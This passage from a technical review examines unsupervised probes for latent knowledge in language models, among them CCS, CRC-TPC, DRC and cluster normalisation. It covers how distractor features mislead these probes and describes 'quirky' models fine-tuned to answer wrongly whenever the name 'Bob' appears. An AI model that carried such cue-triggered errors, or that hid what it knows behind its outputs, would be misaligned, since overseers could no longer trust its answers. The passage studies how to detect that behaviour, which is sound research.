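CCS would also fail without the subtraction of means. The probe could use a direction that encodes only the answer word, giving every "Yes" a probability near 1 and every "No" a probability near 0. Its loss would be almost zero even though its output would not depend on the question.

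CRC-TPC has no explicit consistency term, but EleutherAI, an AI research group, points out that one is hidden in the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \mathrm{Var}(s^+) + \mathrm{Var}(s^-) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s^+, s^-).$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" inputs along a direction. The first two terms reward scores far from zero, much as the confidence term does. The last term rewards directions where one score is high when the other is low. In the example, the topic direction gets 100 + 100 − 200 = 0 and the rightness direction gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

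### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all from 2022 or earlier, on ten datasets with about nine prompts each. Their averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% |
| CRC-TPC | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Zero-shot prediction picks the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability, and calibration shifts the threshold until both answers are picked equally often. The logistic regression used the same pairs of activations as CCS, so the remaining 12.5 points are roughly the gain from adding labels to pairing.

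Among the unlabelled methods, CCS beats guessing by 21.2 points, and CRC-TPC beats it by 20.1 using ordinary PCA. Pairing therefore seems to matter much more than CCS's special loss. Even the remaining 1.1 points may not come from the loss, because CCS also fits the constant $b$, while CRC-TPC always puts its threshold at zero. The difference is also not large compared with the noise, since Burns and colleagues put the standard error of each average at no more than about 0.8 points.

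The results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On T0, CCS reached 77.6% and CRC-TPC only 65.3%, but on RoBERTa, CRC-TPC scored higher, with 65.7% to CCS's 62.1%.

Burns and colleagues were wary of relying on variance because a network could stretch one direction of its activations and compensate in the next layer, which would change the principal components without changing what the network does. Their alternative, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction on which the differences form two tight clusters. It minimises the variance within the two sides of zero divided by the total variance, and stretching a direction doesn't change this ratio. The method averaged 70.2%, almost the same as CRC-TPC, though it reached 79.0% on T0.

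Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS could find anything that the model's output didn't already show. When they put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, the zero-shot accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may have found knowledge that the model still had after the wrong answers misled its output. However, correct answers in front of the question had similar effects, so the prefix may just have disrupted the output. A cleaner test used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, on shop reviews. The candidate answer was in the middle of the text, so the output at the final token should contain little information about it. CCS scored 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to the model.

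### The confidence term brings variance back

CCS is named after consistency but depends more on its confidence term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained it with one term at a time on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, using 30 random starting points. On five datasets where the full loss averaged 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone averaged 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone averaged only 60% to 70%.

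The confidence term must do more than rule out the trivial answer of 0.5 for everything, which is the usual explanation for it. A linear probe without a constant gives that answer if $\theta$ has zero length or points in a direction where the data have no variation. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of $\theta$ and discarding the directions without variation, then trained on consistency alone again. Accuracy was still only 58% to 74%.

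They explain that a probability gets close to 0 or 1 only when $\theta^\top x$ is large. If the length of $\theta$ is fixed, this requires turning $\theta$ towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, directions trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, while those trained with the consistency term alone barely overlapped with the top components. CCS therefore tends to find high-variance directions, as PCA does. This usually helps it, because along a direction where activations barely vary, both members of a pair score about zero and get probabilities near 0.5, which add up to one whatever the question was.

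Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should count only relative to how much the activations vary. This has an exact solution. Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the activations for question $i$ after subtracting the means, stacked into matrices $X^+$ and $X^-$ with one row per question, and let $D = X^+ - X^-$. Their method, DRC (difference-relative contrast), looks for the unit vector $v$ that maximises

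$$v^\top\!\left(D^\top D - X^{+\top}X^+ - X^{-\top}X^-\right)v = -2\sum_i (v^\top x_i^+)(v^\top x_i^-).$$

The sum on the right is most negative, and the whole expression largest, when the two members of each pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. The best $v$ is an eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Standard software finds it directly, with no random starting points. The software also returns the other eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs oppose each other along that direction. A second version, RRC, uses the ratio of the variances instead of their difference and gives very similar results.

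CRC-TPC solves the same problem without the two subtracted terms, which can change the direction it chooses. Topic cancelled exactly in the three-coordinate example, but it would not if the model's representation of the topic shifted slightly with the answer. If the topic scores of the "Yes" and "No" inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the difference in topic has a variance of 100 + 100 − 190 = 10, compared with 4 for rightness, so CRC-TPC chooses topic. DRC scores topic at −190 and rightness at 2, so it still chooses rightness.

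Something like this seems to happen in Llama-2-7B. The first four rows use statements about which country a city is in and which of two numbers is larger. The last two rows use Amazon reviews, and the two members of each pair ascribe different sentiments to the same review.

| Data and token | First component (CRC-TPC) | Best of components 2 to 5 | CCS, median | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99% | 63% (second) | 99% | 99% |
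| Cities, full stop | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% | 99% |
| Comparisons, answer | 100% | 57% (fifth) | 100% | 100% |
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% | 93% |
| Reviews, answer | 94% | 54% (fifth) | 94% | 94% |
| Reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% | 93% |

CRC-TPC is nearly perfectly accurate when applied at the answer token, but little better than guessing at the next token, the full stop. The correctness signal is still present at the full stop, in the second or fourth component. Schouten and Bloem think the first component there is probably a direction with high overall variance, though they did not identify it.

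These results limit the claim that pairing accounts for nearly all of an unlabelled method's success. That claim rests on averages over older models, with activations read at the end of inputs that finish with the answer. When activations were read at the full stop, pairing with a consistency criterion scored about 40 points higher than pairing alone on three datasets.

### A pair can differ in more than one way

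Each commonsense question in COPA gives an event and asks which of two sentences is its more likely cause or effect. No version of the method did well on these questions. At the answer token, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% over the 30 starting points, and DRC scored 53%. But one CCS run reached 68%, which suggests that the model had some information that the other runs missed.

Schouten and Bloem examined the questions with the most extreme scores on DRC's top direction. For the event "The host served dinner to his guests", the option in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the option in which they were gracious scored −2.3. When somebody cut ahead of a man in a long line, confronting the offender scored 2.3 and smiling at him scored −2.9. Unpleasant options scored high and pleasant ones scored low, regardless of which was more plausible, so the top direction appears to track sentiment.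 This interpretation is based on reading the most extreme examples, and a test against separate sentiment labels would strengthen it.

DRC's second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. A researcher without labels would have had a hint that something was wrong, because two eigenvalues stood out on COPA, whereas only one does on a clean dataset. In general, the eigenvalues were more spread out on the datasets where CCS gave different results from different starting points. Looking at the eigenvalues is therefore a useful check, but it shows only how many ways the pairs differ. If sentiment had been the only strong difference, there would have been a single large eigenvalue, and the check would have missed the problem.

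Pairing removes only what the two inputs share. In COPA the two options are different sentences, so their differences in content remain. "Yes" and "No" after the same question are much closer to a clean contrast, but even those pairs can differ in a second way if a prompt contains another opinion or an inserted word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such differences by subtracting means within clusters of similar activations.

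### Where the labels come back

CCS, CRC-TPC and DRC all find their direction without labels. But studies of these methods usually use labels at some other point.

Changing the sign of $\theta$ in the three-coordinate example reverses every answer but leaves the average loss over the two questions at 0.075, so the loss cannot be used to determine which side means "right". Burns and colleagues scored both signs on the test set and kept the better one. They also describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, joining them with "and" must produce a false statement, so whichever side the combined statement falls on is the false side. This assumes that the model handles such combinations correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which calls CCS "largely unsupervised", instead uses examples from the training distribution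 to choose the sign.

Choosing the sign takes one bit of information and barely raises the accuracy of pure guesses. With 400 test questions, the better of a coin-flipping classifier and its reverse averages about 52%. Yet an untrained random direction in paired activations can score far above that, and on some models CCS improves on it only modestly. This is probably because pairing has already removed most of the competing variation. Suppose the best direction is 97.7% accurate and the noise is equally strong in every direction. A typical random direction with the right sign is then about 68% accurate if the differences vary in only ten dimensions, but about 51% accurate if they vary in 4,096.

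A high CCS score should therefore be compared with the scores of random directions with their signs chosen in the same way, rather than with 50%. The *Quirky* paper and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) both include a random baseline.

The direction that CCS finds isn't unique either. Running CCS twenty times on UnifiedQA, with each new direction forced to be perpendicular to all the previous ones, lowers average accuracy only slightly. Removing the single difference-in-means direction, by contrast, lowers the accuracy of both CCS and a labelled probe to about 50%. Each of the twenty directions presumably picks up part of one difference that is spread over many coordinates. A direction's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that it is the model's representation of truth.

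The accuracy of CCS depends heavily on the layer, and finding the best layer requires labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on a set of school mathematics problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS at its best layer and with the better of its two signs, with accuracies of 67% on the same kind of mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca. Even with this help, CCS did clearly worse than the paper's own method, which searches for a set of labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model and scored 77%, 90.9% and 68%.

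Burns and colleagues were more careful to avoid using labels when choosing layers and prompts. They mostly used the last layer, and when a model had both an encoder and a decoder, they chose between them by the unlabelled loss. Their main results average over all prompts. But in the experiments with only a few training pairs, they used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

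Burns and colleagues also balanced their datasets so that each answer was right equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains that if "Yes" is always the right answer, the average "Yes" activation contains correctness as well as the answer word, so subtracting it removes both.

Even a milder imbalance causes problems. Suppose "Yes" is right for 90% of questions in the three-coordinate example. The average rightness is then 0.8 for "Yes" inputs and −0.8 for "No" inputs. Subtracting these averages makes the difference between the two inputs 0.4 when "Yes" is right and −3.6 when "No" is right. If this difference also has noise with a standard deviation of 1, CRC-TPC's threshold at zero classifies only 69% of the questions correctly even along the ideal direction, compared with 98% for balanced data. The AUROC along that direction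 would still be above 0.99 because the two groups remain four units apart. But the variance due to rightness falls from 4 to 1.44, so another feature can more easily become the first component.

In the experiments, both accuracy and AUROC fell. The decline became considerable at a balance of 20 to 80 on film reviews and 10 to 90 on RTE, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so CCS must also have been finding worse directions.

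Canavan and colleagues got a stranger result with Llama 3.1 8B on proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and CRC-TPC much worse, as expected. Training only on incorrect solutions did no harm and sometimes helped, although the argument about averages implies that it should also do damage. Canavan and colleagues describe this result as surprising. The model may represent many of the incorrect solutions as correct, which would make its activations more balanced than the labels, but this is a guess.

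Canavan and colleagues also tried to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unlabelled method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Rare failures are exactly what researchers would like to detect without labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail there without anyone noticing, and researchers would need labels to find out.

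### From no labels to full labels

It is more useful to ask what a method needs from the researcher than whether it is unsupervised:

| Method | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|
| PCA on activations | Nothing beyond the inputs |
| CRC-TPC, CCS, DRC | Pairs of opposite answers, and usually labels for the sign |
| Contrastive PCA | Two groups of examples |
| Probe trained on an easier task | Labels for that task |
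| Difference in means, logistic probe | Labels for the target |

Contrastive PCA comes from statistics and has been used mostly on biological data. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (Hawke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it takes a foreground group and a background group and finds the direction $v$ that maximises $v^\top(C_X - \gamma C_Y)v$, where $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are the two groups' covariance matrices. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary PCA on the foreground. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalise directions that also vary in the background. DRC has the same form, with the differences within pairs as the foreground and the activations themselves as the background. In both methods the researcher supplies information about how the data are organised, which is often much easier to obtain than the right answers.

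EleutherAI built a method, VINC-S, that covers most of this range with four adjustable weights. It finds the top eigenvector of

$$\alpha A_{\text{confidence}} + \beta A_{\text{invariance}} + \gamma A_{\text{consistency}} + \sigma A_{\text{supervised}}.$$

The invariance term rewards directions on which paraphrases of a statement get similar scores, and the supervised term rewards separation between the averages of labelled true and false examples. Setting $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and the others to zero gives CRC-TPC. Using only $\sigma$ gives the difference in means. A mixture might work much better than either method alone.

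EleutherAI trained the probes on easy questions in contexts where a model answered truthfully, and tested them on harder ones in contexts where the model had learned to answer incorrectly. Averaged over all layers, the best mixtures had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The variance term helped and the consistency term did harm, which raises doubts about DRC, since it keeps only the consistency term. The two results may be compatible, because Schouten and Bloem tested a single layer on data like those used for training. But DRC's success at the full stop is not yet a reason to expect it to work when the context changes.

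CCS still does worse than labelled probes on more recent models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting when a model's own written answer is wrong. Averaged over its question-answering datasets, CCS had an AUROC of 0.555 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.617 on Qwen3-14B, while SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled activations, had 0.810 and 0.740. This setting is hard for CCS because freely written answers don't come in natural pairs, and Li and colleagues average the activations over the whole answer. On one set of questions about scientific theorems, though, CCS beat SAPLMA on the Llama model, by 0.748 to 0.699.

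The same comparison includes MIND, whose training Li and colleagues describe as unsupervised. It scored 0.775 on the Llama model and 0.783 on the Qwen model, close to the labelled classifier on one and ahead of it on the other. The lack of human labels therefore can't fully explain CCS's poor results. Much of the trouble seems to come from searching for one direction on which opposite answers disagree, when the data may contain no clean opposites or several kinds of disagreement.

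## What do unlabelled methods find when another feature is stronger?

An unlabelled method that looks for the largest difference between opposite answers will find correctness only if correctness is the largest difference. In ordinary data, researchers rarely know what else differs, so two experiments from 2023 deliberately added a second feature, one in the prompts and the other in the model's training.

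### Random words in film reviews

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) started with a task that unlabelled methods do well, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They made two inputs from each review, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative", so the target was whether the given label was correct. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Their main model was Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model from 2022.

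With the original prompts, the unlabelled methods CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means all predicted the sentiment well. K-means sorts the differences within pairs into two compact groups. With the extra words, all three methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. The CCS results depended on the random starting point, and many of the 50 runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy while others did not.

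The sentiment was still in the activations. A plot of the top three principal components showed a strong grouping by added word and a weaker one by sentiment. Logistic regression, trained on the same pairs with labels, worked well in all the experiments. Farquhar and colleagues report only its accuracy on the training data, which is weak evidence. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeats the test on Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, with 30% of the data held out, and logistic regression reached 94% accuracy, compared with 53% for CCS and 51% for CRC-TPC.

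This test is harsh because the researchers read the activation at the final token, which belongs to the added word itself, and no real dataset looks like this. Even so, when Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a text, the first component still tracked the right choice and the second tracked the added word, so CRC-TPC and k-means did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a Google model trained to follow instructions, was also less affected by the word, although some CCS runs on it still found the word.

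### How a shared word survives the subtraction

Both members of a pair end in the same word, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the word's effect. *Cluster-norm* suggests that the effect can remain because a model may represent a combination of two features along a separate direction. For example, suppose activations have three coordinates. The first depends on the added word and the third on whether the offered answer is right. The second is 4 when "positive" occurs with Banana or "negative" with Shed, and −4 otherwise.

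| Review and added word | "Positive" input | "Negative" input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Banana | (10, 4, 1) | (10, −4, −1) | (0, 8, 2) |
| Bad, Banana | (10, 4, −1) | (10, −4, 1) | (0, 8, −2) |
| Good, Shed | (−10, −4, 1) | (−10, 4, −1) | (0, −8, 2) |
| Bad, Shed | (−10, −4, −1) | (−10, 4, 1) | (0, −8, −2) |

The "positive" and "negative" inputs each average zero on every coordinate, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. Taking the difference within each pair cancels the word coordinate but not the combination. The combination's differences have a variance of 64, compared with 4 for rightness, so CRC-TPC sorts the reviews by added word.

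CCS has the same problem. If $\theta$ has length 1 and points along the combination, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and the loss is about 0.0003. If it points along the rightness direction, they are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.07. A much longer $\theta$ would bring the loss close to zero in either direction, which may be why different starting points led CCS to different features.

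### Any yes-or-no feature can minimise the CCS loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss does not favour correctness over other features. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, a probe can give the "Yes" input a probability of 1 and the "No" input a probability of 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller probability is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. A probe that detects only the length of the question can therefore reach the lowest possible loss.

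This is because the loss compares the two members of a pair but never one question with another, so it can't penalise a probe for giving the wrong questions the same answer. A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, replacing them with 0.2 and 0.7 reverses the answer, but the sum is still 0.1 away from 1. The loss stays the same if the confidence term counts closeness to 1 as well as to 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original formula. With that correction, reversing the answers to any set of questions in this way leaves the loss unchanged.

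These proofs allow the probe to be any function of the question, but a linear probe can classify questions by length only if some direction in the activations combines length with the answer word, as in the table above. The theorems therefore don't predict that CCS will fail on a given dataset, though they do remove the argument that a probe with a low loss must have found the model's knowledge. Which feature CCS finds depends on the activations and the starting point, and in practice it tends to be similar to the one PCA finds. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if the two methods were independent.

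### Opinions in the prompt

The next test used a more realistic distraction, somebody's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly, and CCS did so consistently across starting points. The effect appeared after one mention of the opinion in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, an older Google model, but took about five mentions in the instruction-trained T5-FLAN-XXL.

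The data from Farquhar and colleagues fit two explanations. The methods may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes. The simpler possibility, which Farquhar and colleagues point out, is that the direction only registers whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

Another test removed the matching words. The prompt included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS runs then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, as Alice would, while still answering correctly on other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the right answer. This is the best evidence that an unlabelled method can pick up a simulated person's answers, but it is also the least secure, because *Cluster-norm* tried the test on three other models and got high accuracies throughout.

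Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to have the same problem, because the beliefs of any coherent person also satisfy them. One reply is that a model contains only a few such sets of beliefs, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict internet text. Nobody has counted these representations in the experiments discussed here, so the disagreement is unresolved.

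Even ordinary changes of wording affect unlabelled methods. For Mistral-7B, *Cluster-norm* compares a plain question about whether a claim is true with two versions that first ask for a literal and careful reading. CRC-TPC scored 66% with the plain question and 79% with either of the others, while logistic regression scored 81% every time. Because logistic regression's score stayed constant, it seems more likely that the model had the same information throughout and the instructions made it stand out more. *Cluster-norm* concludes instead that the instructions change the quality of the knowledge itself.

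### Normalising within clusters

If a shared word remains in the activations because the averages mix Banana and Shed prompts, a researcher can average the two groups separately. In the table, the "positive" inputs with Banana average (10, 4, 0) and the "negative" ones average (10, −4, 0). Subtracting each average from its own inputs leaves only the rightness coordinate.

The groups aren't known in advance, so *Cluster-norm* finds them without labels. It averages the two members of each pair, which cancels rightness and the combination but keeps the word, giving (10, 0, 0) for Banana and (−10, 0, 0) for Shed. A clustering algorithm then groups these averages. Within each cluster, the method normalises the "positive" and "negative" inputs separately by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The result can be used to train any unlabelled probe. The researchers tested the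 finished probes with the ordinary normalisation, so that new questions didn't have to belong to a known cluster.

The results for Mistral-7B on film reviews were:

| Added feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Within clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
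| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering recovered more than half of the gap to logistic regression in three of the four cases, but made almost no difference for CRC-TPC with Alice's opinion. The distraction was weaker here than in the original experiment. Most CCS runs scored near 50% on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion instead, so the opinion must have disrupted most of the probes without becoming the feature they tracked.

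Clustering did not reduce the sensitivity to wording. With the plain question, CRC-TPC stayed at 66% and CCS went from 66% to 65%. The researchers also say that the method can't separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a simulated person. The method probably needs a balance of right answers within each cluster, as the ordinary normalisation does across the whole dataset.

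### Newer stress tests

The problem persists in tests from 2026. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, and asked whether the first solution was the more correct. One version of the prompt added that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's answer is the most salient of the three features, but this is still a hypothesis because they did not measure how much variance each feature produced.

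They also tried cluster normalisation against the professor's answer, but it did not noticeably improve CCS or CRC-TPC. This may be because the professor names a different number in every problem, and a remark that keeps changing may not produce any clusters. Half of Farquhar and colleagues' prompts contained exactly the same sentence about Alice, which a clustering algorithm can use to group them.

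Other tests used features that were already in the data. One dataset consists of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement leaned left, every method's answers mostly matched the labels for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. A model of this size may not know whether many of these statements are true, which could explain part of the failure. That explanation is less plausible for a second dataset, made up of online comments, because the model only had to judge the text it was given. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods matched the labels for toxicity about as well as those for sexual explicitness, or better.

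Labels from a different task offered little protection. Canavan and colleagues' labelled number-comparison probe also followed the stronger feature on both datasets.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that correctness would be among the stronger features even if it wasn't the strongest, so they combined the scores of the first 128 or 256 principal components instead of using only the first. The combined score avoided picking up political leaning in the first dataset but still picked up toxicity in the second. Rescaling the scores so that every probe in the combination had the same variance made the results worse on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer.

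Mixing two kinds of question can cause the same failure. In another experiment, the data combined solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no right answer, so a good method would give the opinions intermediate scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that some unlabelled methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Another method, which repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

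Researchers can sometimes test directly whether a probe follows a surface cue. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS on harmful statements and their negations in 16 models, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If a probe had only detected an extra word, its scores should barely change. Scores got worse in the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that those probes depended on the negation. The study targeted harmfulness, but the same check would work for true statements and their negations.

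### Models trained to err on cue

The experiments so far put the distraction in the text, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* builds it into the model. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". When checking addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 347 + 215, the model should accept only 562 for Alice and only 662 for Bob. In sentiment problems, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

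The main test imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model is reliable only on those. The researchers trained a probe on Alice's easiest 25% of examples, tested it on Bob's hardest 25%, and scored it against the true answers. On the training examples, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe that tracks either one fits the labels equally well. On Bob's examples the two often differ, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

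They report the result as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor, 0.53, is how well a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts predicts the truth. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts. Both probes read the final layer. A recovered gap of 0 means a probe does no better than one that learned Bob's errors, and 1 means it does as well as if the model were answering truthfully.

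| Method | Training examples | Recovered gap | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CRC-TPC | Alice's easy ones | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CRC-TPC | All | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The last two rows show the biggest problem for unlabelled methods. They did much worse when trained on data that included Bob's hard examples, even though they should be able to learn from these directly because they need no labels, and even though the researchers used true labels to choose the sign. The mixed data contain at least two new differences, the name in the prompt and Bob's way of answering, and the methods could pick up either one instead of the truth. To get the better scores of 0.54, a researcher has to know which examples the model answers truthfully, which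 is already a kind of supervision.

With true labels, a logistic regression on the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.862 in Bob's contexts, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. The model therefore carried nearly as much information about the right answer when it was about to give a wrong answer as when it was about to give the right one. This may be less true of natural errors, because the fine-tuning changed the models only slightly and required them to keep giving right answers for Alice, which favoured keeping that information available.

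Varying the wording hurt the unlabelled methods here too. With a single prompt format on Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 0.67 of the gap, CRC-TPC 0.59 and the labelled probe on pairs 0.87. With at least ten different formats, the labelled probe still recovered 0.83, but CCS fell to −0.01 and CRC-TPC to 0.06. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought CCS back to 0.52 and CRC-TPC to 0.64. With that question added, CRC-TPC recovered 0.67 when trained on all the data, so the loss from using all the data seems to depend on how much irrelevant variation the prompts contain.

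When CCS or CRC-TPC worked on Alice's easy examples, it usually worked about as well on Bob's hard ones. In this respect the unlabelled methods were more dependable than some labelled probes, which did well on Alice's examples but then matched Bob's errors, especially in later layers.

### Could human labels be worse?

The main defence of unlabelled methods is that a probe trained on human labels may learn people's mistakes. Schouten and Bloem say CCS has the advantage of not assuming that the model agrees with human labels. This matters most for questions that people can't answer reliably.

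The effect of wrong labels depends on the kind of error. If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong in a balanced dataset, the difference in means shrinks from $\delta$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)\delta$. With 20% errors it keeps 60% of its length and still points the same way, so the researcher mainly needs more examples. Systematic errors change the direction. Suppose activations have one coordinate for correctness and one for a confident tone, each equal to ±1 and independent of the other. If people label 70% of answers by their correctness and the rest by their tone, the difference in means is (1.4, 0.6) instead of (2, 0), and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

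The lowest score in the Bob and Alice experiment is an extreme case, because it came from a probe trained on Bob's labels even though the truth could be decoded from the same activations. For squaring numbers, that probe had an AUROC of 0.26, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Human errors are rarely as regular as Bob's, but the result shows that a probe trained on bad labels can miss information that one trained on good labels would find.

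*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also gives evidence that a method without labels can beat human labels. In one task, the model must guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples. The unlabelled method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while prompting the model with the human labels did much worse. The method doesn't look for a direction in the model's activations, so this result isn't evidence that CCS or CRC-TPC would succeed. It also has a weakness similar to theirs. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because that rule isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem.

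Dropping the labels doesn't remove human error if the error is also in the text. Alice's opinion and the professor's answer are both human judgements that can be wrong, and the unlabelled methods found both. A widespread misconception could easily have the same effect, since a model trained on human writing has probably learned to represent it. A researcher would then be replacing label errors, which someone could check on a sample, with errors in whatever feature is strongest.

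Using labels only where people are reliable is more promising. The labelled probe that recovered 0.75 of the gap was trained only on easy examples, and it beat CCS and CRC-TPC on the hard ones. But its easy and hard examples came from the same task. The number-comparison probe that Canavan and colleagues tested had equally reliable labels, and it still tracked political leaning when the task was to judge facts.

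## How many dimensions and labels does the signal need?

On some data, the top principal components separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models short statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, true and false statements separated on the first two components, without labels or contrast pairs. Measurements from 2026 suggest that a few directions also carry most of the signal in more varied data, but account for so little of the variance that PCA can easily miss them.

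### Why simple statements suit PCA

The statements in each of Marks and Tegmark's datasets share a topic and sentence structure, and differ mainly in their names or numbers and in whether they are true. The scatter within each class is therefore small, so the difference between true and false statements can appear in the top principal components. Marks and Tegmark also chose facts that the models almost certainly knew.

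Even on these data, the result depended on the token and the model. The clear plots came from activations at the full stop. At the last word of the statement, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" appeared together whether they were true or false. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model (7 billion parameters), number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

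A toy model offers one explanation of how training could produce such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text where true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. The network can predict what comes next more accurately if it tracks whether the text so far is true. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, but only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a line.

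### Negation adds a second direction

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent whether two names belong together, as well as whether a statement is true. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link names that belong together, but only the first is true. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) likewise describes a small truth subspace, with one direction that tracks truth in all statements and another that reverses under negation.

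One way to write this is

$$h = c + t\,a + t\,s\,b + \text{noise},$$

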